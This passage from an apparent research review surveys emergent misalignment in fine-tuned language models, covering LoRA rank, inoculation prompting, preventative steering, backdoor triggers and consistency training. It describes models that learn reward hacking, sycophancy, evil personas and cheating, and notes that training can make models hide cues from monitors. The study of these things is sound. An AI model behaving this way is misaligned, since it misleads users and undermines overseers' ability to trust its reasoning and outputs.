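The most restricted model was the most broadly misaligned here, even though it had the fewest trained weights. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that a higher-rank update has room to learn the narrow task of writing insecure code, while a low-rank update has too little room and so strengthens a general tendency to misbehave that the model already has. They also tried full fine-tuning with a penalty on the distance from the original weights, and concluded that the rank structure of the update matters here, not its overall size. That conclusion fits poorly with an explanation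 based only on small updates.

The rank-64 models also reached a lower training loss than the rank-1 models, so raising the rank gave both lower loss and less misalignment, which Zhang and colleagues couldn't achieve by varying the schedule. Lower loss therefore doesn't always come with worse alignment. The datasets were different, though, and a higher rank might not have helped with financial advice.

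Full fine-tuning does not always protect against emergent misalignment. Full fine-tuning on bad medical advice produced about 22% misaligned answers in the 32B model and 24% in the 7B model. When trained on insecure code, the 7B and 14B models gave few misaligned answers at any LoRA rank. The effect of LoRA therefore depends on the data and the model.

The optimiser affects how a LoRA update uses its limited rank. In a LessWrong post about joint work with Patrick Leask and Lev McKinney, Jason reports that alignment is damaged more when the optimiser concentrates the update in fewer directions. A regulariser that spreads the update more evenly can reduce the damage. This agrees with the rank experiment and gives developers something to adjust while still using LoRA.

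Kaczér and colleagues ran their whole comparison at rank 32 and a learning rate of 0.0001, ten times the learning rate Drake and Eberstadt used for LoRA. The order in which they ranked the interventions might change with a different LoRA rank or under full fine-tuning. The KL penalty would also be less convenient under full fine-tuning, because developers would need to keep a second copy of the model, whereas with LoRA they can recover the original by switching off the added matrices.

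### How robust is emergent misalignment?

Researchers disagree about how common emergent misalignment is and whether it depends on model size. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, which produced cleaner datasets for studying the effect, calls it a robust result and a concern for fine-tuning the most capable models. Schreiber and Goldstein found it consistently in only two of 12 open models and report that larger models are more susceptible, but Jason's post says that model size and family seem to barely matter.

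Much of the disagreement about how common emergent misalignment is comes from differences in training data. Schreiber and Goldstein found it in two of 12 models trained on insecure code, which also had a weak effect in Kaczér and colleagues' experiments. With medical advice, all 12 models became misaligned. The effect of model size is less certain. Schreiber and Goldstein found a correlation between size and misalignment for code, but it is based on 13 models and, as they acknowledge, depends on the few with more than 200 billion parameters.

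Whether misalignment counts as broad also depends on the definition. In the comments on *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, a sceptic objected that giving bad medical advice and recommending a pyramid scheme are both forms of giving advice. The authors replied that a model shows broad misalignment if it learns the second from the first. Askin and colleagues found that misalignment carries over more strongly within a task than within a topic, which gives the objection some force, although they found that misalignment also spread across tasks.

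Some findings about reversing emergent misalignment may come from superficial properties of the data. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct alternately on risky and safe financial advice. At first, about 40 safe examples realigned the misaligned model, which then stayed aligned even when trained on risky advice again. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, most of the rapid realignment disappeared, and further risky training could misalign the model again. The pattern was similar with rank-1 and rank-32 LoRA.

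Askin and colleagues found that aligned data from almost any of their twelve topic and task combinations brought misalignment close to zero, even when it didn't match the data that had caused the misalignment. The two results are compatible, because aligned data may eventually restore good behaviour while the speed and permanence of the recovery depend partly on features such as length. Anyone who uses safe data as a remedy should therefore compare it with harmful data of the same length and style.

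*When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* examines why studies disagree about whether mixing in safe data works. Using the same two sizes of Qwen2.5 as Kaczér and colleagues, it found that no single property of the safe data explained the disagreement. Much of it came from the evaluation, because lengthening the test prompts substantially changed the measured rate of misalignment. Kaczér and colleagues took their 24 questions from the original EM study, and most are short, so it would be worth repeating their comparison with longer prompts.

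## Inoculation prompting and preventative steering

Inoculation prompting and preventative steering both add an unwanted trait to a model from outside during training, then remove the addition before anyone uses the model. Developers can use them when the training data teaches something harmful along with something useful. The finished model usually shows less of the unwanted trait as a result, though researchers still disagree about why. Kaczér and colleagues included both methods in their comparison of five interventions.

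### The two procedures

Inoculation prompting changes only the prompts in the training data:

1. Write an instruction that asks for the unwanted trait, such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant."
2. Add it to the prompt of each training example, leaving the response as it is.
3. Fine-tune as usual.
4. Use the finished model without the instruction.

Preventative steering changes the model's activations instead, using a persona vector for the trait. Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced this use of persona vectors in 2025. Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, followed their method to compute a vector for "evil":

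1. The model answers a set of questions twice, once with instructions to be evil and once with instructions to be helpful.
2. Another model scores each answer for evil from 0 to 100. The researchers keep a pair only if the evil answer scores at least 50 and the helpful one scores below 50.
3. At each layer, they average the model's activations over the evil answers and, separately, over the helpful answers.
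4. They subtract the helpful average from the evil average, which gives one vector per layer.

During fine-tuning, the developer adds εv to the activations of a chosen layer at every token, where v is the persona vector and ε sets the strength. The vector stays fixed while the weights change, and the developer removes it after training.

Both methods count as explicit regularisers because they affect which solution training reaches. A model can fit harmful responses by becoming harmful in general, or by changing little and relying on the prompt or vector to produce the harm. The two solutions may look the same until the developer removes the prompt or vector. The second probably requires a smaller change to the weights, which would make training more likely to reach it.

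### The first inoculation experiments

Two groups published the method independently in October 2025. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, began with harmless traits. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters, then tested it on general chat prompts. Ordinary fine-tuning taught the model both habits. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the model almost never answered the test prompts in Spanish but still often used capitals.

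They then used three datasets that cause emergent misalignment: insecure code, examples of cheating on tasks, and unpopular tastes in art and music. The same instruction to be malicious and evil greatly reduced broad misalignment on all three, and the models still learned the narrow behaviour.

Inoculation also worked against a backdoor, a hidden trigger that switches on bad behaviour. The training data contained 6,000 insecure programs whose prompts included a trigger string and 6,000 secure programs without it. When the researchers added an instruction to be evil only if the prompt contained "an unusual token", the trigger caused far less misalignment. Because the instruction didn't name the trigger, a defender could use this method without knowing what the trigger was.

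Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned smaller models on data that taught a useful skill along with a fault. Before training, they also measured how strongly each candidate prompt brought out the fault. The last column shows how well this measurement correlated with the prompt's success at preventing the fault.

| Model | Skill | Fault | Correlation |
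|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral | Solving Python problems | Writing code that passes only the visible test | 0.57 |
| Llama 3 8B | Scoring restaurant reviews | Scoring reviews higher if they mention ambiance | 0.90 |
| Gemma 2B | Finding common divisors | Agreeing with a user's wrong answer | 0.57 |
| Qwen 2 7B | Writing persuasive replies | Toxicity | 0.69 |

The restaurant task is a real version of the two-feature problem. Mentions of ambiance were correlated with high scores in the training data and low scores in the test data. The best inoculation prompt recovered most of the accuracy that models lost by learning this spurious feature. In the Python task, Wichers and colleagues also trained Qwen 2 7B only on examples of cheating. With two of the four inoculation prompts, the model still solved more problems correctly than before training.

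Small changes in wording could greatly weaken the effect. Telling Gemma to "behave as if" the user's solution was correct reduced sycophancy, but "respond as if" worked much less well. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* argues that the model must also give the right answer, not just agree less. Its inoculated models rarely gave the right answer on a rebuilt version of the divisor task.

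### Why the prompt might remove the pressure to change

Tan and colleagues propose that an inoculation prompt makes the trait less surprising, which reduces the pressure on the model to change in general. This could work because the cross-entropy gradient shrinks as the correct next token becomes more likely. If the prompt raises the probability of the next token in a harmful reply from 0.01 to 0.9, the size of the gradient falls from 0.99 to 0.1.

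The correlations found by Wichers and colleagues support this account, as does an experiment by Tan and colleagues. They first taught Qwen2.5-7B to answer in Spanish when told "You are Bob" and in capitals when told "You are Alice", then fine-tuned it on answers with both traits. As an inoculation prompt, "You are Bob" kept the model from learning to answer in Spanish about as well as a direct instruction to speak Spanish did, but "You are Alice" was less effective against capitals.

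Other results fit less well. None of the prompts made Qwen 2 7B cheat on the Python task before training, yet some still worked as inoculations. Wichers and colleagues think the model ignored the prompts because it hadn't been trained to follow instructions. It may have learned to follow them during fine-tuning, in which case a test before training would miss the effect. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) also reports that in experiments on emergent misalignment, inoculation prompts often fail to bring out the trait, possibly because the original model refuses harmful requests.

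### Comparing the methods at matched strength

Grant and colleagues compared inoculation and steering in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using 4,681 intensely evil answers. They gave each training example one prompt chosen at random from a set, and varied the strength of inoculation by changing the size of the set. Smaller sets gave stronger protection.

All the answers were rewritten in capital letters so that comparable strengths could be chosen. A selective method would block the evil content but still let the model learn the capitals. The table shows results from this version of the data.

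| Training | Evil score (0–100) | Letters in capitals |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 93.2 | 98.5% |
| Inoculation, 1 prompt | 1.8 | 2.4% |
| Inoculation, 3 prompts | 32.7 | 50.1% |
| Inoculation, 10 prompts | 81.4 | 97.3% |
| Steering, ε = 1 | 61.1 | 96.5% |
| Steering, ε = 2 | 32.5 | 57.9% |
| Steering, ε = 3 | 18.4 | 11.5% |
| Steering, ε = 9 | 1.4 | 11.0% |

The settings that almost eliminated evil also blocked most of the capitals, even though the evil prompt doesn't mention capitals. The training recipe also matters, since a single evil prompt let through 39% of the capitals and 10% of the evil when Grant and colleagues used Tan and colleagues' recipe.

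The main experiments used three prompts and ε = 2 because these settings had similar effects on capitals. On the original data, ordinary training gave an evil score of 91.7, inoculation 31.6 and steering 33.3. On milder data, the scores were 34.3, 2.0 and 1.3 respectively.

Irrelevant vectors and prompts mostly failed to reduce the evil score. Models trained with a random vector of the same length scored 98% as high as unprotected models, and those trained with a sycophancy vector scored 95% as high. The figures were 97% for random sentences and 95% for neutral instructions. Prompts asking for sycophancy had less predictable effects, with final evil scores between 12.1 and 84.0.

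### Removing a trait the model already has

The methods differed much more when the model was already evil. Grant and colleagues took a model with a score of 91.7 and trained it on more of the same data. With steering at ε = 2, it finished 61.0 points below a model trained without protection, and at ε = 9, 88.4 points below. Inoculation made a difference of at most 1.6 points, however many prompts they used. Inoculation did better on a moderately evil model, where single prompts lowered the score from 34.3 to about 25.5, but steering lowered it to 2.1.

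A rough calculation shows how this difference could arise. Suppose training pushes the total amount of evil, the model's own plus whatever the method adds, towards 90. If the vector always adds 60, the model's own level settles at 30, whether it began at 0 or 90. An instruction to be evil may instead bring the total to about 90 from either starting point. Because the total is then already near the target, training would teach a model that starts at 0 little evil and would not reduce the evil of one that starts at 90.

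In line with this, steering lowered the final score by nearly the same amount from either starting model. The reductions differed by at most 2.8 points at the strengths Grant and colleagues tested on both models.

### What the gradients show

Grant and colleagues calculated the gradient of the loss with respect to the activations at layer 20 to see what training was pushing the model to do. They measured the cosine between the evil vector and the direction that would lower the loss. A positive value means that training pushes the activations towards evil, and a negative value means away from it. The table shows averages for the model before any fine-tuning.

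| Addition | Cosine with evil vector | Loss on evil answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0122 | 3.703 |
| Neutral prompts | 0.0145 | 3.831 |
| Evil prompts | 0.0023 | 3.358 |
| Evil vector, ε = 2 | −0.0214 | 3.968 |

The evil prompts lowered the loss and brought the push towards evil close to zero, which fits the explanation that they make the trait less surprising. The vector reversed the push but raised the loss, so steering at this strength can't work by making the answers easier to predict.

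The two measurements are linked because the derivative of the loss with respect to ε equals the sum, over all tokens, of the dot product between the gradient and v. The loss is therefore lowest where this sum changes sign, which happened near ε = 0.75. Above that value, the vector adds more of the trait than fits the data, so training pushes the model in the direction opposite to v.

In the discussion of *Inoculation prompting*, a post announcing the two papers, a member of the Wichers project suggested something similar for prompts, which is that the prompt makes the model behave worse than the training data, so training would not strengthen a bad persona. In this experiment, though, the evil prompts only brought the average push close to zero.

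Grant and colleagues also changed the gradient directly, without adding a prompt or vector. One pass of training on evil data normally gave a score of 90.0. Forcing the gradient to push away from evil at every layer lowered the score to 0.5. On harmless data, forcing it to push towards evil raised the score from 0 to 97.7. Doing the same along a random direction had no effect when training on evil data, so the direction of the push affects what the model learns.

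They still call the explanation incomplete. When they removed the part of the gradient along the evil vector, unprotected training still gave a score of 89.6, so the model could become evil without that part. Removing it during steering weakened but didn't eliminate the protection, raising the score from 23.6 to 43.2. Removing it during inoculation made almost no difference.

The size of the gradient shift is also a poor predictor of the strength of the protection. In Llama-3.1-8B, steering shifted the gradient more than inoculation, but the final evil score was 55.8 with steering and 0.9 with inoculation. Grant and colleagues wrote in an abstract for an earlier version that the two methods work through distinct mechanisms. The later version treats the changes in loss and gradient as possibly two views of the same training signal.

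### Does the model just tie the trait to the prompt?

Riché and Warncke (2026) argue in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* that part of the benefit of inoculation prompting comes from a simpler effect. If every training prompt contains the same sentence, the model may learn to show its new behaviour only when that sentence is present. Any fixed sentence could have this effect, which would suppress useful traits as well as harmful ones when the sentence is absent.

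Later work replicated and extended seven setups from the two founding papers. Irrelevant sentences, such as a fact about Venus, suppressed some traits in most setups, though not in the one with Spanish and capitals. In the emergent misalignment setups, training with one neutral system prompt and testing with another was enough to reduce measured misalignment. Fixed inoculation prompts often suppressed the wanted trait too. Using thousands of rewordings usually restored the wanted trait, but in most cases also brought back some of the unwanted one.

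Riché and Warncke also found that a prompt asking for exactly what the data shows leaves the model almost nothing to learn, and so blocks training in general. They used relatively weak models and one random seed per result, and they don't claim that context explains everything.

There is good evidence that the prompt's meaning matters. Tan and colleagues wrote a placebo that closely resembled a successful prompt but didn't mention faulty code, and it didn't prevent emergent misalignment. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports that strong inoculation reduced emergent misalignment in three 6.9-billion-parameter models from about 7% to 0.2–0.3%, and that inoculation prompts worked better than placebos. Some of the protection remained even when the inoculation prompt was present at test time. If the model had simply tied the trait to the prompt, restoring the prompt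 should have brought the trait back in full.

Grant and colleagues' experiments support both sides. Irrelevant prompts mostly failed, but changing the test system prompt cut the steered model's evil score from 33.3 to 4.8 and the inoculated model's from 31.6 to 1.2, while the unprotected model's fell by only 6.7 points. One prompt that asked for capitals and never mentioned evil also removed 82% of the evil score.

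Irrelevant prompts may have had less effect in Grant and colleagues' experiments than in Riché and Warncke's because removing them changed less of the context. Grant and colleagues normally kept the same system prompt in training and testing and put the extra sentence in the user's message, whereas in several of Riché and Warncke's setups the sentence was the system prompt. Context dependence probably accounts for part of inoculation's effect, so an experiment that compares inoculation only with ordinary training will overstate how much the prompt's meaning contributes.

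### When the trait comes back

Tan and colleagues found that prompts at test time could still bring out inoculated traits. Merely telling a model what kind of code it writes could restore broad misalignment. In Wichers and colleagues' experiments, inoculation made two of the six models more likely to follow instructions to show the fault.

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found that harmless prompts can also elicit misaligned answers. They trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the "malicious, evil" instruction. The resulting models gave misaligned answers when told to be "maximally truth-seeking", but the original model and models trained on secure code did not.

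In another experiment, the researchers mixed 3,000 ordinary examples with 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography and used a distinctive format. After ordinary training, models gave their name as Hitler 31% of the time when asked in that format. The researchers then trained ten models with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. Without the instruction, seven of them gave that name at most 1% of the time. When the instruction was restored, the nine successfully inoculated models gave the name almost every time, much more often than models trained without inoculation. Even an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters often brought the persona back.

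This kind of leakage also occurs without inoculation. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% safe conversations. The model gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but 22.3% of its answers were misaligned when a system prompt told it to format them as Python strings. Good results on ordinary questions, including Kaczér and colleagues' results for interleaving, therefore can't rule out misalignment in contexts that resemble the harmful data.

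A later study suggests why the triggers are hard to guess. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that prompts bring a trait back more strongly when they put the model's activations in a state close to the one from training. Similarity between these states predicted the effect better than similarity in wording or meaning. The evidence is correlational and covers two behaviours in Qwen2.5 models.

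Researchers have started changing the method to reduce leakage. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) adds the inoculation prompt only to examples that contain the unwanted trait, and gives clean examples neutral, unrelated or opposite prompts. In *Inoculation Adapters Improve Upon Inoculation Prompting*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) replace the prompt with a LoRA trained on the unwanted trait. They freeze this LoRA while a second one learns from the mixed data, then discard the first. This adds no text to the prompt, so the model has no fixed sentence to use as a trigger.

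### Inoculation in reinforcement learning

Both founding papers used only supervised fine-tuning. According to Dubiński and colleagues, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic later applied inoculation in reinforcement learning, where models had learned to cheat to earn reward. Inoculation reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90%, and Anthropic began using it to train Claude models.

Dubiński and colleagues tested two possible reasons for this success, using supervised training on false answers to trivia questions. In reinforcement learning, a model trains on answers it writes itself, with the inoculation prompt present. After GPT-4.1 trained on its own false answers, restoring the prompt at test time produced 11.6% misaligned answers, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's. Prompts with similar wording or the opposite meaning no longer had any effect. But training on its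 own answers didn't substantially help Qwen3-32B.

Reasoning may also help, because the model can write an innocent explanation for the false answer before giving it. In DeepSeek-V3.1, including the reasoning in the training data lowered misalignment under the inoculation prompt from 6.3% to 3.1%. Neither experiment used reinforcement learning, so they can't show how much either factor contributed at Anthropic.

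Alex Mallen, a co-author of the Wichers paper, points out that general prompts worked well in Anthropic's reinforcement learning, while supervised fine-tuning needed prompts that described the fault quite specifically. One plausible reason is that in reinforcement learning the model writes its own answers based on how it reads the prompt, so the prompt already accounts for its behaviour. In supervised fine-tuning, someone else's examples may contain a fault that the model wouldn't connect with a general prompt.

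Preventative steering has a worse record than inoculation prompting in reinforcement learning, where it sharply reduced maths accuracy in Kaczér and colleagues' experiments. The choice is less clear in supervised fine-tuning, where Samyani compared the two methods in four settings and found that each had advantages.

### Preparing the model during midtraining

An inoculation prompt written in ordinary words can overlap with the prompts that users write, because those words already have meanings. O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, tried to avoid this by inventing a token and teaching the model its meaning during midtraining, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning. An invented token has no earlier associations, and developers can stop the model from generating it.

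They trained a 120-billion-parameter Nemotron model on about 300 million tokens of synthetic documents. The documents described AI systems that behaved badly in a "quarantine" mode, marked by the new token, and behaved well otherwise. After general chat training, they fine-tuned the model on 18,447 conversations containing risky medical, financial and sports advice, with a system prompt that placed it in quarantine mode. They then tested it without the token.

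When the midtraining documents covered several kinds of bad behaviour, the model gave risky advice 21% of the time and showed broader misalignment 17% of the time on average. A control model with the same fine-tuning prompts but no special midtraining had rates of 49% and 41%. This was no better than ordinary fine-tuning, so in this case an unfamiliar phrase in the prompt gave no protection until the model had learned what it meant. The midtrained models also kept harmless habits from the fine-tuning data, such as answering in German.

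Ordinary inoculation prompting, with 64 rewordings of one instruction, still worked better than midtraining. It reduced risky advice further, matched midtraining on broader misalignment, and preserved more of the harmless habits. The midtraining results didn't carry over reliably to models with 30 billion and 550 billion parameters. Using a special token without earlier associations also didn't prevent leakage, because prompts similar to those used in fine-tuning raised misalignment when the token was absent.

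## Consistency training

Consistency training rewards a model for being consistent across repeated samples, different wordings of a prompt, or internal states, whereas inoculation prompting relies on the model behaving differently with and without a particular prompt. Most versions use the model's own outputs as the target, so people don't need to supply correct answers. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) hopes this could extend alignment training to tasks where the truth is hard to measure, such as advice on designing experiments, but warns that some of these methods could cause misalignment.

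### Two families of methods

Label-generation methods collect answers from the model, choose or rewrite some of them, and fine-tune the model on the result. Penalty methods add a loss that grows with the difference between the model's outputs, or its activations, on two related prompts. David Demitri Africa and Arathi Mani of AISI compared seven methods in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026.

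| Method | Family | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Self-confidence | Labels | Sample three answers and keep the one to which the model gives the highest average log-probability per token |
| Diverse decoding | Labels | Generate three answers in different ways and let a separate ranking model choose |
| Multi-view consistency | Labels | Keep an answer only if it agrees with the model's answer in another format |
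| Self-refinement | Labels | Write a draft, then an improved version |
| Self-rewarding | Labels | Score the answer from 0 to 5 and put the score in front of it |
| Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) | Penalty | Match the outputs on a prompt with a misleading cue to those on the clean prompt |
| Activation consistency training (ACT) | Penalty | Do the same with activations |

### Earlier results on sycophancy

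Researchers developed both penalty methods to stop models from following cues such as "I think the answer is B". In *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-3.5 to give the same answers to questions with a cue that it had given without one. The cue pointed to a random option so that the model wouldn't learn to avoid whatever the user suggested.

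Before consistency training, the model chose a particular wrong answer 23 percentage points more often when the prompt pointed to it. After training, the difference was 3 points. On eight other kinds of bias, the average fell from 43 points to 27. For a control model trained on its own answers without any cues, the figures after training were 16 and 38. About a third of the improvement therefore came from training on the model's own answers, not from the consistency requirement.

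*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) introduced ACT, which penalises the squared distance between the trained model's activations on the prompt with the cue and the original model's activations on the clean prompt. The penalty covers only the tokens that both prompts end with. The table shows how often (in per cent) each model avoided a wrong answer suggested by the user.

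| Model | Before | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 | 64.0 | 61.7 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 | 82.4 | 80.0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 | 73.3 | 74.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 | 80.1 | 79.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 | 86.7 | 89.2 |

Accuracy on the same questions without a cue changed by at most 2.5 points. Both methods assume that the model behaves well on clean prompts. Irpan and colleagues warn that if it doesn't, the methods could make it consistently unsafe, and they filtered their training data to avoid this.

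A later version uses the reverse KL penalty used in RLHF. In *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (Han, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2026), the model answers the prompt containing the cue, and the reference model scores that answer as a reply to the clean prompt. This lowered average sycophancy from 15.4% to 8.1%, compared with 11.2% for supervised training on fixed answers. Supervised training also reduced some models' abilities, including a 28-point drop on a maths test.

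### Starting from misaligned models

Africa and Mani tested what happens when the assumption of good behaviour fails. They fine-tuned models to show one of four faults:

- Reward hacking, or earning a high score without doing the task.
- Emergent misalignment, produced by training on risky financial advice.
- A spurious correlation between the word "ambiance" and positive restaurant reviews.
- Sycophancy about greatest common divisors.

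In the sycophancy data, the user's answer was always correct. The models could therefore fit the data equally well either by checking the answer or by simply agreeing, as in the two-feature problem, and they learned to agree.

The researchers made 100 model organisms from five models of 7 to 20 billion parameters, using five random seeds for each of four faults, and eight more from two 70-billion-parameter models. They then applied each consistency method and measured how the fault changed. They report 602 runs, but their result tables list 682 because the tables include twice as many penalty runs.

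The next table gives the average change for the smaller models in percentage points and, in brackets, the share of runs in which the fault became less common. The table pools all five label-generation methods because the paper gives conflicting averages for some of them.

| Fault | Rate before | Label generation | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 76.1% | −9.1 (58%) | −55.2 (100%) | −48.5 (95%) |
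| Emergent misalignment | 18.0% | −1.8 (61%) | −17.2 (95%) | −17.5 (95%) |
| Spurious correlation | 40.3% | −0.3 (46%) | +9.5 (30%) | −13.2 (70%) |
| Sycophancy | 77.6% | +4.2 (24%) | +18.8 (10%) | +10.0 (35%) |

Sycophancy worsened in most runs with both families. The evidence that label generation reduces reward hacking is weaker, because reward hacking fell in 58% of 125 runs, which isn't clearly different from chance. Across all seven methods and all model sizes, reward hacking fell in 63% of runs, but the penalty methods account for most of the excess over 50%.

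The penalties may also have had large effects partly because they damaged the models. Models trained with ACT and BCT averaged 28% and 26% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, compared with about 52% after label generation. Some of the fall in reward hacking may therefore have happened because the models could no longer do the tasks. A damaged model might also accept a user's wrong divisor because it can't work out the right one.

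### When selection makes misalignment worse

Several label-generation methods sample k answers and keep the one with the highest score. Africa and Mani prove that if the share of misaligned answers at each score never falls as the score rises, selected answers are at least as likely to be misaligned as unselected ones, and increasing k can't lower their misalignment rate. If the share never rises with the score, selected answers are at most as likely to be misaligned as unselected ones, and increasing k can't raise the rate. The proof works because the highest of k scores tends to increase with k.

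Suppose half of a model's answers score high, and 30% of those are misaligned, compared with 10% of the rest. Without selection, the misalignment rate is 20%. With two candidates, at least one scores high 75% of the time, so the rate is

0.75 × 30% + 0.25 × 10% = 25%

With four candidates, the chance of at least one high score is 15/16, so the rate is 28.75%. Adding more candidates brings the rate closer to 30%. If the two percentages were swapped, so that high-scoring answers were the safer ones, selection would lower the rate to 15% with two candidates and 11.25% with four.

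### Why selection explains little

Most of the curves were nearly flat when Africa and Mani measured η. For reward hacking in the 70-billion-parameter chat model, they sorted answers into ten bands by the score each received from the ranking model used in diverse decoding. The share of misaligned answers in each band ranged from 47% to 56%. Even a method that always chose from the worst band would add less than 9 points, but reward hacking in the 70-billion-parameter models rose by 23 points on average.

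A likely reason for the flat curves is that the scores measure something other than alignment. Self-confidence, for instance, favours answers to which the model assigns high probability, and a model trained to cheat may assign as much probability to cheating as to honest work. The theorem also covers only the selected answers, so it doesn't rule out later training enlarging a small difference between them.

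Varying the number of candidates gave more direct evidence. The researchers tried three methods on Llama 3.1 8B, with between one and 16 candidates. With one candidate there is nothing to select, yet reward hacking fell about as much as, or more than, it did with the most effective larger number.

They also ran a control that trained on a single answer per prompt, generated by taking the most probable token at each step, with no scoring, filtering or rewriting. Reward hacking fell by 7.1 points on average and emergent misalignment by 0.8, close to the averages for label generation. Africa and Mani conclude that most of the effect comes from a shift in the distribution of training answers.

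Training on a model's own answers can change it only if those answers differ from what it would normally write. If they were random samples at the model's usual settings, the average gradient at the start of training would be zero, because the model already gives each answer the probability with which it was sampled. Always taking the most probable token, rewriting answers and filtering them all change the mix of answers.

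Africa and Mani treat sycophancy as the exception and attribute its rise partly to selection and rewriting. In the control, it fell by only 0.7 points on average. It fell in just 30% of control runs, not much more than the 24% for label generation, so a few large falls must have offset many small rises. The measured curves for sycophancy were also flat. The standard forms of self-refinement and self-rewarding don't choose between candidates, yet average sycophancy rose with both. In paired comparisons, only multi-view consistency raised it significantly more than the control did (p = 0.042).

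### Stable and brittle faults

Africa and Mani propose that consistency training strengthens faults that stay the same when the prompt or sampling changes, and weakens faults that vary. Multi-view consistency could do this by keeping only answers that match the model's answer in another format. Suppose half of a model's answers are faulty and 60% of the good ones match. If 90% of the faulty ones also match, they make up 60% of the answers kept, but if only 30% match, they make up a third.

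This could explain why reward hacking and sycophancy, which began at almost the same rate, changed in opposite directions. Sycophantic answers followed a rigid pattern of agreement and praise, while reward hacking took many forms. The researchers also compared the answers of an 8-billion- and a 70-billion-parameter model to the same prompts. The KL divergence between the two was about ten times higher for reward hacking than for sycophancy.

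That measurement is indirect because it compares two models of different sizes, so it may show that reward hacking changes with size, not that it is unstable within one model. The spurious correlation is also hard to explain with this account. Relying on one word seems at least as stable as agreeing with the user, but label generation barely changed that reliance, and one penalty increased it while the other reduced it.

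The results from the 70-billion-parameter models further complicate these findings. Africa and Mani applied each label-generation method once to a base model and once to a chat model, giving ten runs per fault.

| Fault | Runs in which it fell | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 0 of 10 | +23.0 |
| Emergent misalignment | 10 of 10 | −22.2 |
| Spurious correlation | 9 of 10 | −25.5 |
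| Sycophancy | 4 of 10 | +8.2 |

Reward hacking fell on average in the smaller models but rose in the larger ones. Africa and Mani suggest that larger models cheat more coherently, which would make the fault more stable, but they didn't measure this separately. They call the results exploratory. The ten runs for each fault started from only two model organisms, and the larger models were trained with different learning rates and numbers of passes through the data.

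### Reconciling the sycophancy results

Africa and Mani attribute the conflict with earlier studies to the starting models. Irpan and colleagues used ordinary models whose answers to clean prompts were usually not sycophantic, so training for consistency reinforced good behaviour. On this account, the result depends on the answer that serves as the target. Gemma 2 2B followed users' wrong suggestions about half the time, but it still improved because the target was its answer without the suggestion.

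Later work on ordinary chat models supports this. In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) reduced sycophancy in five such models, using methods that included new penalties on attention patterns and on the activations inside each layer. They also used BCT to fix the leakage that inoculation prompting can leave, by training inoculated models to respond to requests containing the inoculation prompt as they would without it. Misalignment under that prompt fell to nearly zero in three models.

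The explanation fits label generation well, since a sycophantic model writes its own training answers under that method. The type of starting model matters too. Label generation raised sycophancy by 19.8 points in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B but lowered it by only 0.2 points in the chat version. Earlier training on human preferences may have prevented an increase in the chat version.

This explanation fits the penalty methods less well. In Africa and Mani's example of a training pair, the clean prompt asks for a greatest common divisor without suggesting an answer, so there is nothing for a sycophantic model to agree with. Training the model to match its behaviour on that prompt should have reduced sycophancy. The 18.8-point rise in sycophancy with ACT still lacks a good explanation, unless the loss of general ability caused it.

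### What models learn to ignore

Lower sycophancy scores don't show that a model has learned to judge a user's suggestions. In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) trained two small chat models with four consistency methods on the same data. They tested the models on questions the models had answered wrongly without help, adding either the correct answer or another wrong one as a cue. Before training, the models followed each kind of cue more than half the time. Training reduced the influence of correct cues about as much as that of wrong ones.

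Earlier evaluations used only wrong cues, so a model that ignored the user entirely would have scored well. The improvement also depended on where the cue appeared. Every training cue came before the question, and when Gupta and colleagues moved the cue to the end of the prompt, ACT and the attention penalty removed less than a tenth of the models' tendency to follow wrong cues.

BCT trains the model to match whole answers that never mention the cue, so it also discourages the model from saying that a cue influenced it. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (Imran, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) found that, on questions where a cue still changed the model's answer, models mentioned the cue less often after BCT. This would make their reasoning less useful to anyone monitoring it.

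Their alternative uses reinforcement learning to match only how often the model gives the suggested answer. If that rate is p with the cue and q without it, each answer to the prompt with the cue earns

−(p − q)(T − p)

where T is 1 if the answer follows the cue and 0 otherwise. With p = 0.4 and q = 0.05, following the cue earns −0.21 and not following it earns 0.14. The reward doesn't depend on what the model writes about the cue. On kinds of cue not used in training, this method reduced cue following at least as much as BCT, and models mostly kept mentioning the cues.

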